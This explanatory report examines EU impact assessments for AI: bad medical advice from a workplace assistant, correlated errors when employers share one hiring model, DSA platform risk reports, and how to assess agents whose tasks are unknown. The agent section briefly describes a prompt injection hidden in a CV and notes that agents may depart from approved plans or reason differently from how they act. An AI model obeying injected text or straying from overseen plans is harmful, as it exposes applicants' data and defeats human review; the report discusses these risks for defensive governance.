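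The code lets providers skip certain steps, such as giving outside evaluators free access, for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, the model must, among other conditions, score no higher on relevant tests than an accepted reference model. The reference model may have gone on the market before July 2025, even if nobody has fully assessed it under the code. This shortcut spares providers needless repetition for weak models, and it will rarely help with frontier models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. But it means the code treats older models as acceptable unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

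### Bad advice from a company's assistant

The third hazard is the easiest to overlook. A private parcel company gives its warehouse staff a general assistant for any question they have at work. A worker writes that his chest feels tight and his left arm is numb, and asks whether he can finish his shift. The assistant tells him he has probably strained a muscle. He carries on working and has a heart attack.

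Article 27 does not require a FRIA from the company, which is private and provides no public service. The assistant is also not a high-risk system if its purpose is only to answer general questions. The Act may require that staff know they are talking to an AI system, but this would not have helped the worker, who already knew.

The code covers the subject, since public health and safety are both among its five types of risk. But bad medical advice is not one of the specified risks, and weaker models give it too. The provider could therefore conclude that the risk is not systemic and test only for the rarer dangers it must examine. Another provider might conclude that the risk is systemic, because staff trust a fluent, capable model more and one fault could affect thousands of companies. The text allows both conclusions, so a worker's protection may depend on which model the employer bought.

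Other EU rules partly cover this gap. Employers must assess risks to their workers' health, and a DPIA may be necessary if the assistant processes sensitive data on a large scale. A careful assessor could find the danger under either duty, but lawmakers wrote these rules for dangerous machines and personal data, so she might never ask what the assistant says about chest pain.

If the worker died, the code's rules on serious incidents could apply. A signatory that learned of its model's involvement would have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days. The limit is 15 days for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. Such reports could lead providers to add the risk to their lists, but someone would first have to connect the death to a conversation on a phone.

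If a manager asks the same assistant which workers to dismiss, that is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the system's provider, including managing risks to fundamental rights. The parcel company might become a provider without noticing, though it is unclear whether one manager's question is enough to change a system's purpose. As a private employer, it would still not have to carry out a FRIA, although a public hospital using the assistant in the same way would.

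### Dates, guidance and enforcement

Of the two assessments, only the one for systemic risk is enforceable so far. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to providers that have not signed the code, because the duties come from the Act.

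The deployer's assessment comes later. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices, which Article 27 does not cover. For 16 months, therefore, the provider of the city's model has an enforceable duty and the city does not, although the city may already have to carry out a DPIA.

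The delay at least gives the AI Office time to finish its template for FRIAs, which the European Commission's Recital 96 page describes as a questionnaire that should make compliance easier. Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's page from after the Omnibus vote in June 2026, still describes the official template as in development. This is weak evidence of the AI Office's progress, but it is consistent with the lack of any announcement that the template is ready. Meanwhile, public bodies can use the questionnaire in ECNL's guide, which takes them through an assessment in five phases.

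Guidance on general-purpose systems in high-risk uses is also unfinished. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under Article 6, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the July changes by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Companies need the final version to settle cases such as the manager's question about dismissals. A provider's terms may forbid using its assistant to judge employees, even though the assistant readily does so. If those terms keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, providers can easily avoid the duties for high-risk systems. If they do not, nearly every capable assistant could be high-risk, including one that a company uses only to write letters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines to come, including one on the risk management required for high-risk systems.

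The Omnibus also extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Easier access to data such as applicants' ethnic origin could help the maker of the benefits software test it for bias before the city buys it.

The AI Office will need enough specialists to question what providers leave out of their reports. When the drafters finished the code in 2025, they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI development. They also expected that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. If the office has to read hundreds of reports, it may have little time to ask why a provider considered discrimination and then dropped it.

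## Assessing effects that build up across many uses

Suppose the hospital's assistant leaves something important out of one handover note in 10,000, and one such omission in 50 injures a patient. At 100 notes a day, the hospital can expect about one injury in fourteen years, so its assessor would be right to rate the risk as low. If 2,000 similar hospitals use the assistant in the same way, the omissions will injure about 146 patients a year. All 2,000 assessments can be correct and still omit this figure, because each assessor looks only at her own hospital.

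### Three ways in which effects build up

In the handover example, small harms add up, and anyone who knows the harm per use and the number of uses can calculate the total. The electricity and water that models consume add up in the same way. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues place environmental effects on a "biospheric" level, separate from effects on individuals and society. A hospital would be unlikely to list these effects, because its share is tiny.

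A shared model can also repeat the same error wherever it is used. The omissions in handover notes harm different patients more or less at random, but a recruitment model that marks down foreign diplomas harms the same nurse each time she applies to an employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

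Finally, many uses together can change an institution or a market. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025) describes an Austrian employment agency's chatbot that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards information technology. A woman can ignore one such answer, but thousands of them could make the labour market more divided by gender. Hiring may change too. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate over types it has little information about. If no hospital hires nurses with foreign diplomas as a result, no hospital learns how well they work, so nobody has the evidence to correct the model.

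Changes of this kind are the hardest to predict because they depend on how people respond. They may also get less attention from researchers. In the literature that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed, fewer papers focused on lock-in or overdependence on AI than on bias or unreliable output.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose 100,000 suitable people all apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all five employers will wrongly reject, on average, one person (100,000 × 0.1⁵). If the employers share one model that makes the same errors for each of them, all five will wrongly reject the same 10,000 people.

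| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if all use one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns contain 50,000 wrongful rejections, 10,000 by each employer. In either case, an employer that tests its software carefully will therefore write "wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants" in its assessment. It cannot tell from its own records which column applies, because that depends on what the other four employers decided about the same people.

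According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), few organisations can afford to build their own automated systems, which may be why employers end up with the same software. The paper also argues that a shared system can become a bottleneck that shuts the same people out of many opportunities.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the pattern in the right-hand column outcome homogenisation, and measures it by dividing the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate expected if their decisions were independent. The result is 1 for the middle column and 0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000 for the right-hand one. If the shared model improved and wrongly rejected only 1% of suitable applicants, far fewer people would be rejected everywhere, but the ratio would rise to 100 million. An assessor should therefore report the observed rate as well as the ratio.

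The employers' errors can overlap even if they use different models. Suppose they use five different models, and 10% of suitable applicants have unusual records, such as foreign diplomas. Each model wrongly rejects 60% of these people and about 4.4% of everyone else, for an overall error rate of 10%. Even if the models' errors are otherwise independent, all five will reject the same 780 or so of the 100,000 applicants. Buying from different suppliers helps a great deal, but far less than the middle column suggests.

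### How similar different models' errors are

The best evidence that different models make the same mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33%. In another set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An employer that replaces one leading model with another may therefore still get many of the same errors.

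These percentages can't go directly into the five-employers calculation because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong about the same person. Kim and colleagues' experiment with job applications is more relevant. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match.

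They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%, since every firm would have picked the same quarter. Some of the 20% were probably candidates whom any competent recruiter would turn down, so the figure overstates wrongful exclusion.

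The most recent models in that study date from 2024, but newer measurements are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Asking several models and following the majority is therefore a doubtful safeguard. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

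Neither of the newer studies is about hiring, but their human figures are still useful because they show that people's errors overlap too. Recruiters who distrusted foreign diplomas would have rejected the same nurse at several hospitals before any of the hospitals bought software. Decisions made without AI are therefore not completely independent, and the true effect of a shared model is smaller than the table's jump from one person to 10,000.

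### Whether a shared model leaves more people without a job

Hedden and Raghavan think critics of shared algorithms exaggerate this danger. If one hospital hires the nurse at the top of a ranking, the next hospital to use the same ranking can hire the runner-up, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, although the choice of algorithms affects which ten.

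When firms use the same hiring algorithm, a candidate's chance of being hired need not fall if nobody knows in advance whom the algorithm will favour. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out only when she is ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. If each firm uses its own ranking, she misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. Her chance of missing out is one in three in both cases.

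Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 posts. When all the firms used one model instead of a mixture, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. But the firms did worse, because they more often missed the best applicants. Similarly, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each firm on its own.

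Sending more applications also helped less when firms all used the same model. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were then only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some people have less time to apply. For the nurse with the foreign diploma, though, it means that applying again does little good.

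Hedden and Raghavan are right that the five-employers table does not predict unemployment, but their argument is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. For example, a city can grant housing benefit to everyone who qualifies. If every city used a model that misjudged clumsily written letters, more families would go without the benefit, and the money would not necessarily go to anyone else. A hospital that is short of nurses might leave a post empty instead of going further down its ranking of applicants.

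They also argue that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. This is plausible, but someone still has to check the algorithm for bias. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, yet researchers have done little work on what happens when several firms share one.

### Strategic assessment in environmental law

Environmental lawyers faced the same problem long before AI. Ireland used to exempt peat extraction sites below a certain size from environmental assessment. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against this, because many small sites could together destroy a bog without anyone assessing the damage. Including neighbouring projects in an assessment helps, but by the time a developer applies to dig at one site, the authorities may have already decided how much peat the region will produce.

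The EU therefore adopted a directive on strategic environmental assessment in 2001. It requires authorities to assess many kinds of plans and programmes, such as those for transport or land use, before adopting them. Authorities have to describe the likely effects, including cumulative ones, compare reasonable alternatives, consult the public and monitor the effects afterwards. They must take the findings into account but may still adopt a harmful plan.

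A health ministry could do something similar before buying one assistant for 2,000 hospitals. It could estimate the 146 injuries, compare them with the injuries that nurses' own omissions cause, and consider buying from two suppliers. The Dutch government's central assessment of Copilot was a step in this direction, although it assessed the product rather than a plan for using it.

Strategic assessment is probably the best approach for public purchasing, because the ministry has a plan to assess and the power to change it. It is less useful for private employers who each happen to choose the same popular AI model, since nobody drew up a plan. Environmental assessors can also return to a specific place, such as a bog, and measure its water level every year, while the people an AI model affects may live anywhere and not know that they share a problem. The directive has made strategic assessment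 routine for European planners, but there appears to be no established equivalent for AI, so its value there can only be inferred by analogy.

### HUDERIA: adding democracy and the rule of law

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor analyses the system's context, consults the people it may affect, rates the risks and plans measures against them, then repeats the process as circumstances change. HUDERIA supports the Council's treaty on AI, but states may use another method.

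The two additions direct attention to institutions. In a FRIA of its housing benefit software, a city would concentrate on applicants who might wrongly lose their benefit. With HUDERIA, it should also ask whether officials could still explain a refusal. It should ask, too, whether the courts could cope if thousands of people appealed, a question that applicants would be unlikely to raise themselves.

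But the city would still be assessing one system with its own information. It might suspect that appeals from every city using the same model would overwhelm the courts, but not know how many other cities used it. HUDERIA's question is useful, but a single deployer often lacks the data to answer it. There does not yet seem to be a public collection of completed HUDERIA assessments that would show whether the question changes decisions.

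### What the yearly platform assessments have produced

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides much more evidence, because it makes companies publish their assessments. The largest platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year. "Systemic risk" is a broader term here than in the AI Act. The second yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026) explains that it includes risks from a service's design, its algorithms and the way people use it. The assessor therefore starts with an entire service and all its users. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), 19 of the 25 services then covered published their first assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024.

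Reviewers have mostly been disappointed by these reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the first reports paid too little attention to how platform design creates risk and were vague about data and methods. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL found the later reports better organised but not meaningfully better in content. TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most at risk or how it reached that rating.

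The European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe analysed the reports of November 2025 and found that platforms still blamed threats to elections on outside actors and largely ignored the part played by their own design. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and concluded that people outside the platforms still know too little to judge whether the platforms' measures are sufficient. This is a serious weakness, because effects on institutions are the area where assessing a whole service should have the greatest advantage over assessing a single use.

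A platform with all the data can still measure its accuracy badly. ECNL reports that users of X appealed against about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach and won 1% of those appeals. X took this to mean that its labels were about 99% accurate, but the figures don't measure the accuracy of the 98% of labels that nobody challenged. TikTok claimed more than 98% accuracy for its automated moderation but restored 43% of the removed items that users appealed. Both TikTok figures could be correct, because people mainly appeal when a decision looks wrong. To find the true error rate, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of all its decisions.

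Effects can also build up across several platforms, and the Board's yearly report is supposed to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that the first edition mostly summarised what others had written. She also shows that the companies' severity ratings are hard to compare, because Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four and TikTok five, while Google used no scale. The second edition mentions concerns about the effect of AI chatbots on minors' mental well-being, but it still does not say which countermeasures are good practice.

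Comparing risk reports from different years has also become harder. The review *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, December 2026) reports that Meta and several other companies changed how they score risks. Many auditors also declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating. Deloitte left seven potential risks out of its audit of the online shop Shein for this reason.

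The assessments have been of some use, though. Scott and Jahangir report that Google added to its assessments the risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. An auditor rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking users' ages across its site. The Commission can also punish companies that break the rules. Its fines under the DSA had reached €870 million by the end of August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

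### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT was designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Search Engine Journal describes ChatGPT as the first chatbot to receive this status, so there is no record yet by which to judge OpenAI's assessments.

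The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging, but the DSA covers risks from a service's "related systems", which could include chat. This matters because a teenager who confides in ChatGPT about an illness may never trigger a web search. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission will at least be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable.

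Outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A newspaper loses almost nothing when one reader stays on Google, but it may not survive if most of its readers do.

None of this would reveal the problem of the five employers, even if their recruitment software ran on an OpenAI model. The DSA applies to ChatGPT as a service, and an applicant rejected by another company's software is not using ChatGPT.

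### What an assessment of many uses needs

To find a shared error, an assessor needs data from many deployers. Matching real applicants across five employers would show which people all five rejected, but it would also create a sensitive file on every job seeker. A simpler method is to send the same 1,000 test applications, all from people whom experts consider suitable, through each employer's software. Each employer would wrongly reject about 100. If the errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no application that all five rejected. With the five overlapping models described earlier, all five would reject about eight of the same applications, and with one shared model they would reject the same 100. A deployer could not run this test alone, because it has no access to its competitors' software.

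The assessor also needs a baseline measurement of what happened without AI. If nurses used to leave something important out of two handover notes in 10,000, and these omissions were just as dangerous, the assistant would halve the number of injuries and spare 146 patients a year. The same number of injuries could therefore be a reason to withdraw the assistant or to introduce it everywhere, depending on the baseline. Somebody has to examine the nurses' notes before the hospitals adopt the assistant, and no single hospital writes enough notes to measure such rare injuries reliably.

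Tests and old records are less useful for assessing changes in institutions. To find out whether a shared model is driving nurses with foreign diplomas out of the profession, an assessor would have to follow employment figures for years and separate the model's effect from the effects of changes in immigration, wages and training.

Finally, someone must have the authority to act on the result. If all five employers used one model and one of them switched to another whose errors were independent, the number of suitable applicants rejected by all five would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. But the employer that switched would still wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, so its own assessment would give it no reason to switch. The model's provider could correct the error for everyone, and a regulator could require the correction, if either of them knew about the error. If the five employers were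 public hospitals in one EU country, they would all have to send their FRIAs to a market surveillance authority. But the six required points include neither the name of the underlying model nor an error rate, so an official with all five documents might still be unable to tell whether one suitable nurse or 10,000 had been rejected by all five hospitals.

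## Assessing an AI agent before its tasks are known

Suppose the hospital replaces its chat assistant with an agent that can read and send e-mail, open and change files, and search the web. A personnel manager asks it why three nurses resigned this spring. The agent might read their resignation letters, compare their sick leave with their colleagues', look up what they have posted online, and write to people who worked the same shifts. The assessor has to finish her form before the manager sets the task and the agent chooses these steps, and who is affected depends on what the agent finds along the way.

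### Which fields the assessor can complete

The six points of a FRIA are a useful test even where the law does not require the assessment. For this agent, the assessor can complete only part of each point.

| Point | What she can write beforehand | What she cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process and purpose | Which staff may use the agent, and which tools it has | The tasks they will set, and the steps it will take |
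| (b) Period and frequency | A one-year trial with 50 users | How many searches or e-mails each task will involve |
| (c) People affected | Staff, and people named in files the agent can open | People it finds online or writes to |
| (d) Risks of harm | The worst that each tool could do | Harm from an unexpected combination of steps |
| (e) Human oversight | Which actions need approval | Whether the reviewer will understand an unfamiliar request |
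| (f) If something goes wrong | Who can switch the agent off, and where to complain | Whether the people harmed will find out |

The gaps in (c) and (f) are connected. The agent may read a nurse's resignation letter that mentions her husband's illness. He has never worked at the hospital, and he cannot complain because he does not know that the agent has read about him. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the British regulator's report on agents, calls this "invisible processing" and warns that it could prevent people from exercising their rights. The agent may also infer from the pattern of sick leave that one of the nurses was pregnant, although the manager asked only about resignations. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an agent could infer such sensitive facts while pursuing its purpose. The assessor can do this in advance, because she only needs to consider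 what someone could learn by comparing the files the agent can access.

She could complete point (a) by writing "helping staff with their work". The ICO warns against this too, because organisations may choose a purpose broad enough to cover anything an agent might do. It wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing. Doing so would help the hospital describe how it sets up the agent and stores its records, but the stage in which the agent carries out tasks would still need a purpose that covers both booking a meeting room and investigating three resignations. The ICO's report dates from January 2026 and is not formal guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*.

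Outsiders can also set tasks through prompt injection. For example, if a job applicant hides a line in her CV telling the agent to send her the other applications, the agent may obey it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats contact with outside systems as a risk factor partly for this reason. A list of permitted users under point (a) therefore does not cover everyone who can influence what the agent does.

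### Counting the possible sequences

An agent with three tools that takes two steps has 3 × 3 = 9 possible sequences of tool calls, and an assessor could write a sentence about each. The hospital's agent has more tools, because searching the mailbox, reading a message, sending one and deleting one are each separate tools. With 20 tools and five steps, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences. At one minute per sequence, the assessor would need more than 25 years of 40-hour weeks to cover them all.

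That figure doesn't count the different inputs each call can take. Sending an e-mail to the ward sister is a different act from sending the same e-mail to a newspaper. If each tool accepted only 100 different inputs, the agent would have 2,000 choices at every step and 2,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶, possible sequences. Real tools accept far more inputs, since an e-mail can contain any text.

The number of possible sequences makes the assessment look harder than it is in one respect, because most of them are harmless or pointless. A hospital decides which cupboards a new nurse may open, taking special care over the one with the morphine, without listing every order in which she might open them. An assessor can similarly go through 20 tools in an afternoon and decide which ones the agent may use.

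But some harms arise only when an agent combines actions. Reading a patient's file and writing to a supplier are both part of a hospital's work, but an agent that does one and then the other may send the supplier a diagnosis. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At five minutes each, the assessor could examine the pairs in about two working days, but the groups of three would take her more than two weeks. IMDA recommends a more selective method called taint tracing, in which the assessor maps the agent's workflows and follows how untrusted data could move through them. For example, she would start from the applicant's CV and look for any way text in it could lead to an outgoing e-mail.

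### Stalled projects and narrower agents

Assessors in companies and public bodies have the same difficulty. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that under conventional risk management, an organisation should assess each new activity before it starts and list everything the activity includes. Nobody can list the activities of an agent with a broad remit, and its behaviour varies from one run to the next. Risk assessors therefore refuse to authorise it, and many such projects never get past the experimental stage.

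Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice but give no count of stalled projects, so "many" is an informed impression. It is consistent with the agents they came across in the market, most of which either did internal work that a person or a program could check, such as writing code, or dealt with customers under tight restrictions.

The usual way to get approval is to restrict the agent until it fits an ordinary assessment. Bank of Singapore has done this, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Its agents read a customer's tax returns and property documents and draft a memo on where the customer's money came from. They run only when a set workflow calls them, and they make no decisions. An assessor can describe that use in a sentence and knows that the customer is the person most affected. The hospital could complete all six points if it limited its agent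 to drafting replies to job applicants, but that would not be the product the manager wanted.

Private users face no such delay. Reid and colleagues observe that people who run open-ended agents such as OpenClaw for themselves can approve their own use without asking a risk department. As a result, the most flexible agents may go unassessed.

### Approving plans, or treating the agent as a new employee

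Reid and colleagues mention two possible ways to assess a general-purpose agent without narrowing it. One is to approve each plan instead of the agent. Before investigating the resignations, the agent would submit a list of steps, and the manager or a reviewer could strike out the comparison of sick leave. The reviewer would know the purpose and most of the people affected, which the assessor didn't know when she filled in the form.

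However, agents revise their plans as they work. A letter that mentions bullying might lead this agent to investigate the ward sister, who was not in the approved plan. The reviewer would need to see every significant revision. The agent may also depart from its stated plan, and Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it follows.

One method for preventing data leaks would also let a reviewer rely on an agent's plan. The agent writes its plan as a program, and separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any transfer to an unauthorised destination. The agent therefore cannot depart from the plan halfway through. The method works well for calculating average sick leave per ward, but less well for an investigation, in which each answer determines the next question.

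The other possibility is to extend the agent's duties as evidence accumulates, as an employer might with a new employee. The hospital might start it on booking rooms, then let it answer routine e-mails, and give it access to personnel files only after some months. If it completed 300 tasks without a harmful action, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below 1%, by the same reasoning as for samples of conversations. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tasks.

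Those figures hold only for tasks like the ones already completed. A nurse who has been careful with medicines for a year will probably be careful with records too. This inference is weaker for an agent, because models can be very good at one kind of work and poor at another that looks similar. If an agent has chosen 300 meeting rooms well, that is little evidence of how it would handle an investigation. An organisation can also run many copies of one agent, so a flaw that the trial missed would appear in all of them, whereas 50 new employees would make different mistakes.

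Reid and colleagues themselves object that an employee can lose her job or face a court, but an organisation cannot punish an agent or hold it to account. A good record can still help predict how the agent will behave, but the hospital has to name a person who answers for it. The ICO likewise insists that the organisation remains responsible for the data its agents process. The named person cannot rely on the threat of dismissal to keep the agent careful when nobody is watching.

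### Starting from what the agent can reach

Most of the risk factors in IMDA's framework concern the agent itself rather than its use. They include which sensitive data the agent can read, whether it can change anything or only read, which outside systems it can contact, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The framework also considers the field in which an organisation uses the agent, since an error in a payment matters more than one in meeting notes. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by Singapore's digital ministry, dates the first version to 22 January 2026. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

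The assessor can fill in a form of this kind for an agent with no fixed tasks.

| Permission | Whom the agent could affect | Can the hospital undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Read personnel files | Staff, applicants and people mentioned in the files | Not after the information has spread |
| Send e-mail within the hospital | Staff | Partly, by sending a correction |
| Send e-mail to any address | Anyone with an e-mail address | No |
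| Search the web | Anyone with information online | Not after the manager has read the results |
| Delete files | Anyone who relies on the files | Only if there is a backup |

The third row shows where the list of affected people becomes useless. One remedy is to limit whom the agent can contact. If the hospital lets it write only to 200 approved addresses, the assessor can find out who those people are, even though she cannot predict the agent's tasks.

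IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the access it needs, and to enforce limits through access controls instead of written instructions, which the model may not follow. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent should never have more authority than the person who gives it the task. This rule is sensible, but it may still leave the agent with broad access. A personnel officer, for example, can probably open thousands of old files but has neither the time nor a reason to do so. An agent with the same access would have the time, and might open them in response to an unusual request.

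Assessors also learn little about fairness from an agent's permissions. To rank all nurses by how likely they are to resign, the agent would need to read files and send an internal e-mail, just as it would to compile a holiday rota. The two tasks would look the same in the table above, but a manager might use the ranking to refuse someone promotion. Assessing permissions is a good way to find leaks, deletions and unwanted messages, but assessors can't find discrimination without knowing what the output is for.

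### Sorting agents, or their tasks, into classes

Organisations cannot examine every agent equally closely, so several proposals sort them first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions: autonomy (how far an agent acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). A score for autonomy alone would be misleading, because an agent such as AlphaGo, one of the paper's examples, chooses its own moves but can affect nothing beyond a game of Go. The hospital's assessor cannot list the tasks of a highly general agent, and she cannot list the steps a highly autonomous one will take even when she knows its task.

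The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels, according to another case study in IMDA's framework. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick check, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. Those at higher levels also get a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces its rules while the agent runs, and it will not enable that much autonomy until the software is in place. MSD therefore does not rely on the impact assessment alone for the agents that are hardest to predict.

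Dayos, a company that sells AI agents, instead scored every type of request before an agent took over its internal IT help desk. The company based the scores on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Settle the request with the user; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
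| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Propose a solution, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is close to a set of small use-specific assessments, and it works because people bring a help desk a limited range of problems. But a request can fall into more than one group. An employee who asks to open a confidential folder is making an access request, which the agent is allowed to resolve, but granting it could also count as a change to permissions, which the agent isn't allowed to make. The safeguard also depends partly on the agent's judgement, because the agent reads each ticket and decides how urgent and complex it is. Dayos regards every action in the first group as reversible, but withdrawing an employee's access after two weeks doesn't undo her having read the confidential files.

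An office agent would be harder to manage this way because staff can ask it for anything. The hospital could sort the requests it expects into classes and send any unfamiliar request to a person for review. This would be safest at the start, when people would review nearly every request, but their workload would also be highest then.

### Assessing again while the agent runs

When the agent is about to write to a former colleague of one of the nurses, the purpose is known, the message names the people concerned, and nothing has happened yet. All three assumptions of a use-specific assessment therefore hold for this one action. If the agent pauses then, someone can do a very small impact assessment with facts the hospital lacked when it approved the agent.

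IMDA recommends pauses for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and messages, and when an agent behaves unusually. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the agent's authority at every privileged action instead of once at the start, because the request may since have been passed on or become outdated.

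The main problem is volume. If 50 people each give the agent 20 tasks a day, and each task includes two actions that need approval, reviewers will receive 2,000 requests a day. At one minute each, that is full-time work for four people. Reviewers with this much to read tend to trust the software and approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load, slowing the agent down when requests exceed the limit, and letting automatic rules handle minor, reversible actions. If only one action in 20 went to a person, reviewers would have 100 requests a day, or less than two hours' work, but the rules would have to identify correctly which actions need human review.

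The hospital can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by adding requests it knows are wrong. If they stop 80 out of 100 of these test requests, and about ten real requests a day are harmful, roughly two harmful requests will get through each day. Reid and colleagues propose tests of this kind, but these can only include mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

A reviewer who sees one action at a time can also miss their combined effect. Reading three resignation letters, checking the wards' sick leave and sending the manager a summary may each seem reasonable, but the manager may learn from them together that a particular nurse was depressed. To notice this, the reviewer needs the history of the task. However, IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, because people don't read long logs. A short request that names the people affected and the sources of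 the data is probably the best compromise.

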